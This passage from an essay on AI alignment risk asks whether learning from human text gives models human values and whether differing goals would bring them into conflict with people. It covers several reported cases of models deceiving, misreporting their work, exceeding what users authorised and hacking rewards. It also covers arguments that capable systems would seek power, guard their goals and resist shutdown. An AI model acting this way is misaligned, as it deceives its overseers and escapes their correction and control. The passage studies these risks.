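A language model learns from text that people wrote, and developers then reward it for conduct that people like, so its goals aren't drawn at random from all the possible ones. It would be surprising if this training left no trace of human values. Some optimists think it leaves enough that the old worry about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips is out of date.

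### The argument from human data

A language model has to encode something about grief, tact and duty to predict how a nurse's letter to a grieving family continues. Training on billions of pages gives it a detailed picture of what people care about, including much that no programmer could write down. Petersen doubted that anyone could specify whether a staple counts as a paperclip, but a language model can already describe what people use paperclips for.

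The reward stage therefore doesn't have to teach human values from scratch. The model can already continue a text in the voice of a kind and honest assistant, and developers only need to make that voice the default. If they succeed, the optimist says, the model will have goals close to human ones because it learned them from people, much as a child does.

Training on human data can teach a model what people value without making it share those values. The same model can continue a text in the voice of a fraudster, which requires an equally good grasp of human weakness. Learning to predict text teaches a model about everyone's values, so what it ends up aiming for depends heavily on later training.

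Human values in a machine would also bring benefits and risks. People's writing is full of ambition, envy and revenge, and a machine that learned human ambition from it would be a rival to people.

The training data has a further gap for a superintelligence. People have written a great deal about how to treat a neighbour, an employee or an enemy, but they wrote as beings who needed others and could lose to them. The only descriptions of minds far above humanity come from religion, fiction and forecasts. A model could learn from ordinary text how a decent person behaves among equals and still have little guidance on how to behave when it has no equals.

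### How training can miss

Suppose a developer rewards a model for answers that raters approve of, and a user asks about a document that the model can't find. If the model admits this, raters give it 0.4 on average. If it invents the contents, it gets 1 when the rater believes it and 0 when the rater catches it. If raters catch 30% of inventions, inventing averages 0.7, so training will favour it. Training will favour honesty only if raters catch more than 60%.

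The developer wanted true answers but rewarded answers that raters believed. This is a reward error, like the one that led the boat to circle for points instead of finishing its race. The error also gets worse as models become more capable, because raters who catch most of a weak model's fabrications may catch few of a strong one's. The same reward that trained the weak model to be honest could then train its successor to deceive. If the successor outperformed every human at persuasion, raters would catch only the fabrications that later events exposed.

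Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end. The agent was still good at clearing obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, and nothing in its training had distinguished the two.

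A designer can fix the coin problem by putting coins in other places. The equivalent fix for a superintelligence would be to train it in situations where it really could take control from people, and reward it for declining. Nobody could safely arrange that. Simulated opportunities might work, but only if the system mistook them for real ones, and current models can often detect when they are being tested. So training could hardly include the situation in which the system's goals would matter most.

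### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, support this worry with the one known case in which a process somewhat like training produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors' genes to spread. It produced people who want sex, sweet food, friends and status, all of which led to surviving children on the savannah. Many people now use contraception to have sex without having children, and they don't care that natural selection favoured reproduction, though they understand that it did. On this view, a superintelligence could likewise understand what its developers rewarded but pursue something else that had only accompanied it in training.

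One of the comparison's several weaknesses is that evolution and training use different methods. The human genome has about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte of data, while a brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't specify most of what a person comes to believe and want. They build a brain that learns, and selection acts only on how many descendants the person leaves. A training algorithm instead adjusts the model's own parameters after every batch of examples. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who rejects the comparison, argues that training is more like learning within a person's lifetime. Parents often pass on their values that way, though not always.

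Natural selection also had no foresight, so it couldn't test how early humans would behave with contraceptives and select against that behaviour in advance. Dog breeders could do something like this, and over many generations they turned a dangerous predator into an animal that mostly likes people. But the breeders were always cleverer than the dogs. If puppies could have worked out which behaviour would get them chosen, breeding from the friendliest would have been much less reliable.

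The best objection to the comparison with evolution is that a language model has concepts early humans lacked. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could only work on cruder desires that happened to promote it. A language model has a concept of helping people before the reward stage of training begins, so training could in principle give it that goal directly. This makes a good outcome considerably more likely than the history of contraception suggests. But the model also has a concept of pleasing a rater, and wherever raters make mistakes, pleasing them earns more reward than helping.

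Evolution is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often a learned goal will differ from what the training process rewarded. Even in this case the divergence was only partial, since most people still want children. But the comparison does refute the claim that rewarding an outcome for long enough must produce an agent that wants that outcome. Learning how far real models' goals diverge requires studying the models themselves.

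### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in many other ways. They took well-behaved models and trained them further on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code that contains security holes, without warning the user. GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 such examples.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), one of several follow-ups, reports that the retrained models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none.

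In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, for instance because a teacher had asked for it. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on the code implying that the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

Researchers disagree about what changed inside the models. Some think a model contains many possible characters and the training promoted a nasty one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead interprets the result as an erosion of the good conduct that earlier training had produced. Neither interpretation supports the claim that human data makes a model's values secure. GPT-4o was trained on a large part of what humanity has written, then trained at length in good conduct, and further training on a few thousand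 examples undid part of the effect.

If a model's dispositions are linked, so that training one changes the others, then the effects of good training may also spread, and a developer wouldn't need to cover every situation. But the effects of a mistake could spread in the same way.

Anthropic has tested this with its own training tasks. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic reviewed the environments it was using for reward-based training and found problems in more than 10% of them, such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with exploitable rewards. In simulations, the model acted harmfully in pursuit of its tasks and sometimes tried to alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had released showed comparable behavior.

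This experiment is closer to practice than the one with insecure code because the flaws in its training environments were real mistakes by developers. But nobody would normally train a model only on faulty environments, as this experiment did. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward exploitation in training can make a model prone to long sequences of potentially harmful actions, but it doesn't regard this as the only cause of misalignment.

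### Whether models have values of their own

If a model only imitates whatever character the conversation suggests, it may have no stable goals to worry about. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to find out whether models have stable goals. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then checked whether one consistent scale of value could account for all the answers.

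In their statistical model, the value of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A system that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would fit no such scale, because its choices go round in a circle.

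Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models fit the scale better, which means their preferences are more coherent. Some of the values they found were disturbing. By their estimate, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Presumably no developer intended either result. Mazeika and colleagues warn that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

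Critics have good reasons to doubt that the numbers measure values. A model asked to choose between two groups of strangers must name one even if it regards them as equal, so a slight habit of naming one more often will look like a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that language models' apparent cultural values could shift with small changes in how a survey presented its questions. The researchers also derived the exchange rate between lives from a curve fitted to many choices. Nobody has seen GPT-4o sacrifice ten people for one, and if asked directly, it would probably say that lives are equal.

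The coherence finding is more persuasive than the ranking of nationalities. It suggests that as models improve, it will become harder to dismiss their preferences as mere imitation. But the trend comes from models well below superintelligence, and coherent preferences can be good or bad. Human preferences are often incoherent, so a system whose preferences became more coherent would, in that respect, become less like the people it learned from.

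### Whether developers can repair bad dispositions

Failures in training would matter less if developers could correct them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can make these corrections. They chose ten common failures, including deception, power seeking, flattery of the user's opinions and reward exploitation. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them on a small open model, comparing results and trying again. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on a single chip.

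A method's score was the share of the remaining gap it closed. If a model is honest in 60% of cases and a method raises this to 90%, it has closed 30 of the remaining 40 points, or 75%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the gaps closed. With two tests, closing 80% of one gap and 20% of the other gives a geometric mean of 40%, and closing only one gives zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing a single test.

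The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in almost every case in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

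Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was not quite fair. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. Monitoring caught these cases, and none were included in the reported results.

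In the most relevant experiment, a weaker system trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its training in good conduct. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the early version to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This fits the hopeful argument well. If so few examples could bring the early version that close to the released one, it presumably had most of what it needed already.

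But the two models were only two points apart on an index of general ability, and people could still check the results. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures somebody already knows how to measure. They didn't test whether the repairs last through long further training by reward. When the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which is the same problem as in the coin example. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats the alignment of models smarter than people as a separate question from whether AI can speed up alignment research. A superintelligence could fail in ways nobody had thought to measure, and then the agents would have no measure to optimise.

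### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers see more of their models than anyone else does, and their recent judgements are mixed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with an earlier model whose risk the company had rated "very low". On 1 September, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". During 2026, AI agents from more than one company had acted on outside organisations' systems without authorisation, and Anthropic said that disclosures of this kind had made it less certain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the incidents involving its own models.

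Two sceptics who claim no special knowledge of AI write in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* that they see little evidence of agents acting of their own volition. They may be right, but an agent that exceeds its instructions because training rewarded persistence is still misaligned, whether or not we call its behaviour voluntary.

Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, but adds that the testing "still has limits". The model's *System Card* (2026) kept the rating at "low" rather than restoring the old one, which makes sense if the company's doubts were partly about its tests.

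A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic describing that model as both its best-aligned to date and probably its greatest alignment risk. Suppose a new model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, but does a hundred times as much damage each time. The expected damage is ten times higher. A superintelligence would need to behave far better than any current model to be equally safe.

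The reasoning behind the rating also limits how far it applies to a superintelligence. The first claim supporting the assessment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anybody noticing. A system that outperformed everyone at planning and deception would have such capabilities almost by definition. The limitations listed in the report include that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. These points don't make "low" the wrong rating for Opus 5.5, but a superintelligence would need a different argument.

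Outside checks have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work for METR "relatively lightweight" because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

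GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in OpenAI's tests, and the company shelved it in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it was also better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

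That sounds like a reward error, in which training for persistence weakened respect for limits, but OpenAI hadn't yet found the cause. Whatever the explanation, the case counts against the simple version of the hopeful argument. Astra had presumably learned from much the same human writing as its predecessor, but its conduct got worse as its ability grew. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and Mowshowitz thought it also often exceeded its instructions.

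It is reassuring that OpenAI noticed the problem and gave up a launch because of it. But a developer who retrains a model until it passes will get either a model that behaves well or one whose faults the tests miss. Suppose 20% of candidate models have a dangerous goal, all the others pass, and the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones. About 5% of the models that pass are then dangerous. If the candidates are clever enough that the tests catch only 10% of the dangerous ones, the figure is about 18%, barely lower than before testing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control.

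Companies also have commercial reasons to trust their own tests. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, as saying that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough".

Most alignment tests examine one model at a time, but a superintelligence might consist of many copies working together. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A good test result for one copy may therefore be weak evidence of how ten thousand copies would behave together.

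### Proposals to build the interests in

Two of the best-known AI researchers think developers should deliberately build concern for people into AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail once it was much smarter than people. He proposed giving it something like maternal instincts. A baby's cries largely govern what its mother does, and Hinton knew of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

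This idea is attractive because it doesn't rely on people remaining more capable than the system. If a system cared about people for their own sake, greater ability would help it look after them. However, Hinton conceded that he didn't know how to build such instincts, and developers' current methods can fail to instil them. Training a model to act like a mother could produce a system that cares about people, or one that has only learned which behaviour looks maternal to a rater.

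Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if the maternal instincts work. Most children grow up and take over their own affairs, but people in the care of a superintelligence might never do so. Even a devoted superintelligence would then be much like the guardian who keeps everyone safe against their will.

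Yann LeCun responded that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. LeCun doesn't think training on text can produce a safe and highly intelligent system. In the design he set out in 2022, one component predicts what would follow from each possible plan, another assigns the prediction a penalty, and the system carries out the plan with the lowest penalty. Engineers would fix some of the penalties permanently, so later training couldn't change them. He has suggested that the objectives fixed in this way include submission to humans and empathy.

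For example, a household robot might receive a penalty of 1 for every minute it takes to fetch coffee and 1,000 for hitting somebody. A route through a crowded kitchen takes two minutes and has a 1% chance of a collision, so its expected penalty is 2 + 10 = 12. A route through the garden takes five minutes and has no risk of a collision, so its penalty is 5. The robot goes through the garden because it chooses the plan with the lowest expected penalty, not because a rater once approved of similar trips.

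If the cost functions are fixed, later training cannot erode good dispositions as it did in GPT-4o. But the robot still has to recognise people and predict collisions, and it would probably learn to do both from data. If its detector overlooks one arrangement in a million, a weak planner will rarely come across that arrangement, but a very powerful planner that searches billions of plans for the one with the lowest cost will tend to find plans whose harm the detector misses. "Submission" and "empathy" are also much harder to detect than a collision.

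Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to fixed objectives for another reason. If engineers specify an objective wrongly, a system that is certain of it has an incentive to stop them from correcting it. He prefers machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a machine would treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it had made a mistake. LeCun can answer that a submissive system would let itself be switched off anyway, but it would also obey whoever seized control of it.

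LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by building it, finding the faults and improving the design. Jet engines became very reliable this way, although some of the early ones failed badly. Engineers could keep improving them because even a bad failure could not stop anyone from building the next engine.

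## Whether different goals would put it in conflict with people

The fourth premise of the argument for danger is that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human interests. Different goals do not have to lead to conflict, since neighbours usually want different things and still get along. The usual reason for expecting conflict is that almost any goal gives a powerful system a motive to take things that people need.

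### Why different goals may call for the same means

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that even a robot built only to play chess would, if powerful enough, resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. It can't play chess while it is off, and more computers would help it play better. If its designers stopped it from editing its own code, it would treat the restriction as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the work.

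In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but most have a reason to, since trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals. He calls the idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

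Bostrom lists five things that would usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever the goal is: continuing to exist, keeping the same goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The system therefore has reasons to protect both itself and its goal. For software, keeping the goal may matter more than survival. If a program has a thousand copies, the rest can still pursue its goal after one is deleted, but copies with a different goal would not help achieve it.

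A modest goal might not limit how many resources a system would use. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the system has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside for it or it has something better to do.

Bostrom also gives exceptions. A system with reliable expert advisers may not need to become more intelligent, and a system's equally powerful rivals may already have taken the available resources. He thinks nobody fully understands how several superintelligences would behave towards one another. His argument is most convincing for a system without rivals. If such a system's goal were to calculate digits of pi, it might cooperate with people for years and then turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

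### A toy case

Suppose a system must press one of two buttons. The left button leads to outcome A, and the right button lets it choose later among outcomes B, C and D. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a reward for each outcome at random from the same range. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so in three cases out of four the best outcome is B, C or D, and the system should press the right button. If A is shutdown, the system will have a reason to avoid it in three cases out of four, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

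*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result that doesn't require random draws. The proof considers every way of rearranging a given set of rewards among the outcomes. For example, if A is worth 10 and the others are worth nothing, the system should press the left button. In the other three arrangements, where B, C or D is worth 10 instead, it should press the right button. In many environments, at least half of the arrangements favour the action that keeps more options open, whatever the set of rewards. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), raises this to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in the small environment that the first paper used as its example.

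Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it as the average reward an agent could expect from a given position, across many possible goals, if it acted perfectly. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with only one possible outcome can expect 1/2. With a free choice between two outcomes it can expect 2/3, and with three it can expect 3/4. Pressing the right button therefore increases the system's power in this sense without necessarily reducing anyone else's.

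A game of Pac-Man ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other positions. Turner and colleagues conclude that staying alive would be best under most ways of rewarding those positions, even though hardly any of these reward schemes resemble the game's real scoring.

Their result about shutdown assumes that the agent acts perfectly and cares only about its long-run average reward. An agent that cared only about the next second would have no reason to keep options open for later. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they did not prove it. They also say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it from others.

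### Whether the theorem applies to trained systems

Developers don't choose a system's goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't learn much about a trained system's goals by counting the possible ones. Thorstad gives the example of a man who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but this doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Training can also make conflict with people more likely, as rewards for persistence may have done in GPT-6.1 Astra.

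Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", which the system can never leave but where it can count sheep in nine different ways. With random rewards, the best of the 12 outcomes is now in Dreamland in nine cases out of 12, so most goals would favour counting sheep forever. A sensible system would presumably regard the nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, in which case the number of outcomes was never a good guide to its choice. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the options open to a working system really are different. If its goal is to change anything in the outside world, Dreamland is as useless to it as shutdown.

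In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom expected. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a random number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be above that average as below it. If Sia faces a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, so random desires give us no reason to expect her to seize resources rather than carry on calculating pi.

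With three or more actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one whose result is predictable. In Gallow's illustration, the chances for three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%, rather than a third each. The value of a gamble is an average over many possible results, so it is rarely extreme. A predictable action is more likely to be either the best or the worst, and Sia chooses the best. This convergence differs from the one Bostrom described. For example, if Sia made herself more intelligent, she might find her next decisions harder to foresee, which leaves more to chance.

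Gallow finds that when Sia has to make a series of choices, she also tends to keep her present desires and, as in the toy case, to choose actions that give her more choices later. But he finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. Even the tendency to keep one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

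Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires are independent seems unrealistic. A system that values a world with a million paperclips will probably value a world with a million and one about as much. If a system's goals concern a few broad features of the world, gathering resources could be the first step in the best plan for most such goals. In an online discussion, Gallow accepted that people could object to how he spreads probability over desires, but asked which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair challenge, and answering it again requires knowing which goals training tends to produce.

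### How much power a system would pursue

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him do what he wants, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

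Thorstad therefore separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The argument for danger depends on the third claim, while the theorem about keeping options open mostly supports the first. Gallow has suggested that getting rid of people might even reduce a system's options, because the system would have fewer agents to interact with.

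Thorstad expects advanced systems to weigh other values against their main goal. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer ruled out giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it would do during a task.

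Thorstad is right that the third claim doesn't follow from the first, but it is plausible for a system that can always use more resources and cares about nothing else.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

A system that wanted as many resources as possible might still buy them instead of taking them. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, people could have something to sell even to a machine that was better than them at everything, because the gains from trade depend on how much of one thing each side has to give up to produce another. Suppose Ana and a machine can both mine zinc and draw up engineering designs. If Ana gives up fewer designs for each tonne of zinc than the machine does, the machine can gain by buying zinc from her, even if it is better at both tasks.

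| In one hour | Zinc | Or designs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 kg | 100 |
| Ana | 2 kg | 1 |

In an hour, Ana can mine 2 kg of zinc or make one design. The machine is ten times better at mining and a hundred times better at design, so it gives up five designs for each kilogram it mines, while Ana gives up only half a design. Both gain if Ana mines for an hour and swaps her 2 kg for two designs. She gets one more design than she could have made in that time, and the machine saves eight, because it would have given up ten designs to mine the zinc itself.

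But this calculation leaves out the land and energy needed to keep Ana alive. In an eight-hour day she mines 16 kg of zinc. Suppose the land and energy that feed and house her for a day could instead run a second machine for two hours, which would mine 40 kg. Whoever controls the land and energy would then get 24 kg more by giving them to the machine. Ana would still have a comparative advantage in mining, but she would produce less than the machine could with the resources that keep her alive.

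With enough land, Ana could live on part of it and might become rich by renting out the rest. But if she owned none, she couldn't earn enough to eat, even in an honest market. Something similar happened to horses. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around the First World War to about 3 million by 1960. Horses owned no pasture, and the work left for them was often worth less than their feed.

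Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would often have reasons not to take everything. If people could punish theft severely enough, it would trade. If it were too strong to punish but had rivals, people could move to whichever system took the least. If people had nowhere to go, it would still benefit from what they produced, so Thompson expects it to tax them like a "rational autocrat" rather than ruin them.

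In the model with no escape, the system can take S this year by seizing everything, but then gets only s in each later year because people have lost their reason to produce. Alternatively, it can take a smaller amount T every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, taxing is better when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose a superintelligence could either seize everything people have, which brings in 100 this year and 20 in each later year, or tax them, which brings in 60 every year. Taxing is better if δ, the value it places on income a year from now relative to the same income today, is above 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

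This result depends on people being more productive than whatever could replace them. If the system used the seized land to run machines that brought in 70 a year, seizing everything would bring in more than taxing in every year, so the system would do it however patient it was. Thompson concludes that full predation requires that people can't punish the system, that they can't escape and that the system is impatient. But if people are easy to replace, the system doesn't have to be impatient.

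Thompson's last case is a system with only one opportunity to take anything. People could threaten to produce only what they need for themselves. There would then be no surplus to steal, and the system would have to pay in advance to get more. This has the same limit, because the threat only works if the system wants something it can't get more easily without people.

Thompson recognises that a system might need nothing from people but still harm them as a by-product, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But a self-sufficient system might not want anything they could offer.

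Survival under an autocrat would also fall far short of what most people want. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and expects that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if doing so increased output. People might live that way for centuries without any say in their future.

Some researchers want to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the short term, since these would have less reason to gather power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns, based on his model, that a powerful system of this kind would also have less reason to leave people with anything. The proposal therefore seems safest while people can still control the system, and could backfire if they lost control.

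### Whether legal rights for AI would make peace pay

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to make trade between people and AI more reliable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that people and misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking though both would be better off at peace.

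For example, suppose each side gets 3 points if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Attacking earns a side one more point than keeping the peace, whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 point each, although they could each have had 3 by keeping the peace.

Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems the basic economic rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which companies already have. A system could then sell its work, keep the money and go to court if a customer refused to pay. Suppose this trade adds 2 to what each side gets from peace, for a total of 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4, so neither side gains by starting a war. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting than by doing nothing, so each also needs some confidence that the other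 will stay peaceful.

They think giving AI systems a right not to be harmed, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict, because it wouldn't give either side new income that it would lose by fighting. Their case for economic rights rests on human safety, so it doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

The numbers would be different for a superintelligence. If it could defeat people easily, it might get 4 from an attack whether or not they fought back. If human work were worth little to it, trade might increase its gain from peace only slightly, from 3 to 3.5. It would then do better to attack, and no human court could stop it. Legal rights therefore seem more useful for getting along with the systems that come before superintelligence, especially if those systems can help people with safety research.

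The law might still protect people later if many AI systems used it to settle disputes among themselves. They might worry that if they took people's property, their own would be next. But slave-owning societies had detailed property law and reliable contracts among owners, and that did not help enslaved people. AI systems could similarly protect each other's property without protecting people's.

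### Whether a little concern for people would be enough

If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it might leave them alone because it would give up so little by doing so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, partly because they may care a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

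How much concern would be enough depends on how the system values additional resources. Suppose it gives human welfare a weight w and all its other goals a weight 1 − w. It leaves people a share h of its resources and keeps the rest. If each doubling of resources is equally valuable to either side, the returns are logarithmic, and the system chooses h to maximise

w ln h + (1 − w) ln(1 − h)

Suppose a system gives human welfare a weight of w and everything else it values a weight of 1 − w, and each kind of value grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If people get a share h of the resources, the best h is where moving a little more to people gains as much as it loses elsewhere, so w/h = (1 − w)/(1 − h), which gives h = w. A system that gave human welfare 1% of the weight would leave people 1% of the resources.

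With linear returns, every unit of resources is worth as much as the last. The system then maximises wh + (1 − w)(1 − h), where w is the weight it gives to people's interests and h is the share of resources it leaves them. Each unit left to people adds w to this total and subtracts 1 − w, so the system leaves them nothing if w is below one half, even if it is 49%.

Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If a system had captured all the Sun's energy and its returns to energy were logarithmic, it would need to give people's interests a weight of only about one in two billion to leave Earth its sunlight.

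But logarithmic returns are a generous assumption. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a system with any such concern would regard leaving people nothing as infinitely bad, which is much stronger than "slight concern" suggests. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, people's share is roughly w², and the weight w has to be about one in 47,000. This is still small, but more than 40,000 times larger than before.

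The diminishing returns have to apply to human welfare in particular. If the system values paperclips linearly but human welfare logarithmically, people's share is w/(1 − w), where w is the weight it gives human welfare. This is almost the same as w when w is small. If it instead values human welfare linearly and paperclips logarithmically, a small w again leaves people with nothing. The first bit of sunlight would plausibly matter much more for human welfare than the last, because it would keep everybody alive. But a system that cared about the total number of happy minds might value each additional one equally, and would then have no special reason to protect existing people.

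Yudkowsky replied to the argument about sunlight in a 2024 essay. He pointed out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, would be about $77, but Arnault won't give someone $77 just because they ask. Being able to afford a gift easily is not a reason to make it. This is true, but many billionaires give much larger fractions of their wealth to strangers. If a superintelligence were as kind as they are, people might do well. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly doubt that it would have any such kindness.

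They also think that sparing Earth would mean giving up more than sunlight. Waste heat from a vast industry on Earth could make the planet uninhabitable, so the system would have to limit its industry or move it elsewhere. People might also build a rival superintelligence, so even a system that didn't want their resources could have a reason to stop them. It might do this without killing anyone, for example by preventing them from making advanced chips, but people would then lose control over an important part of their future.

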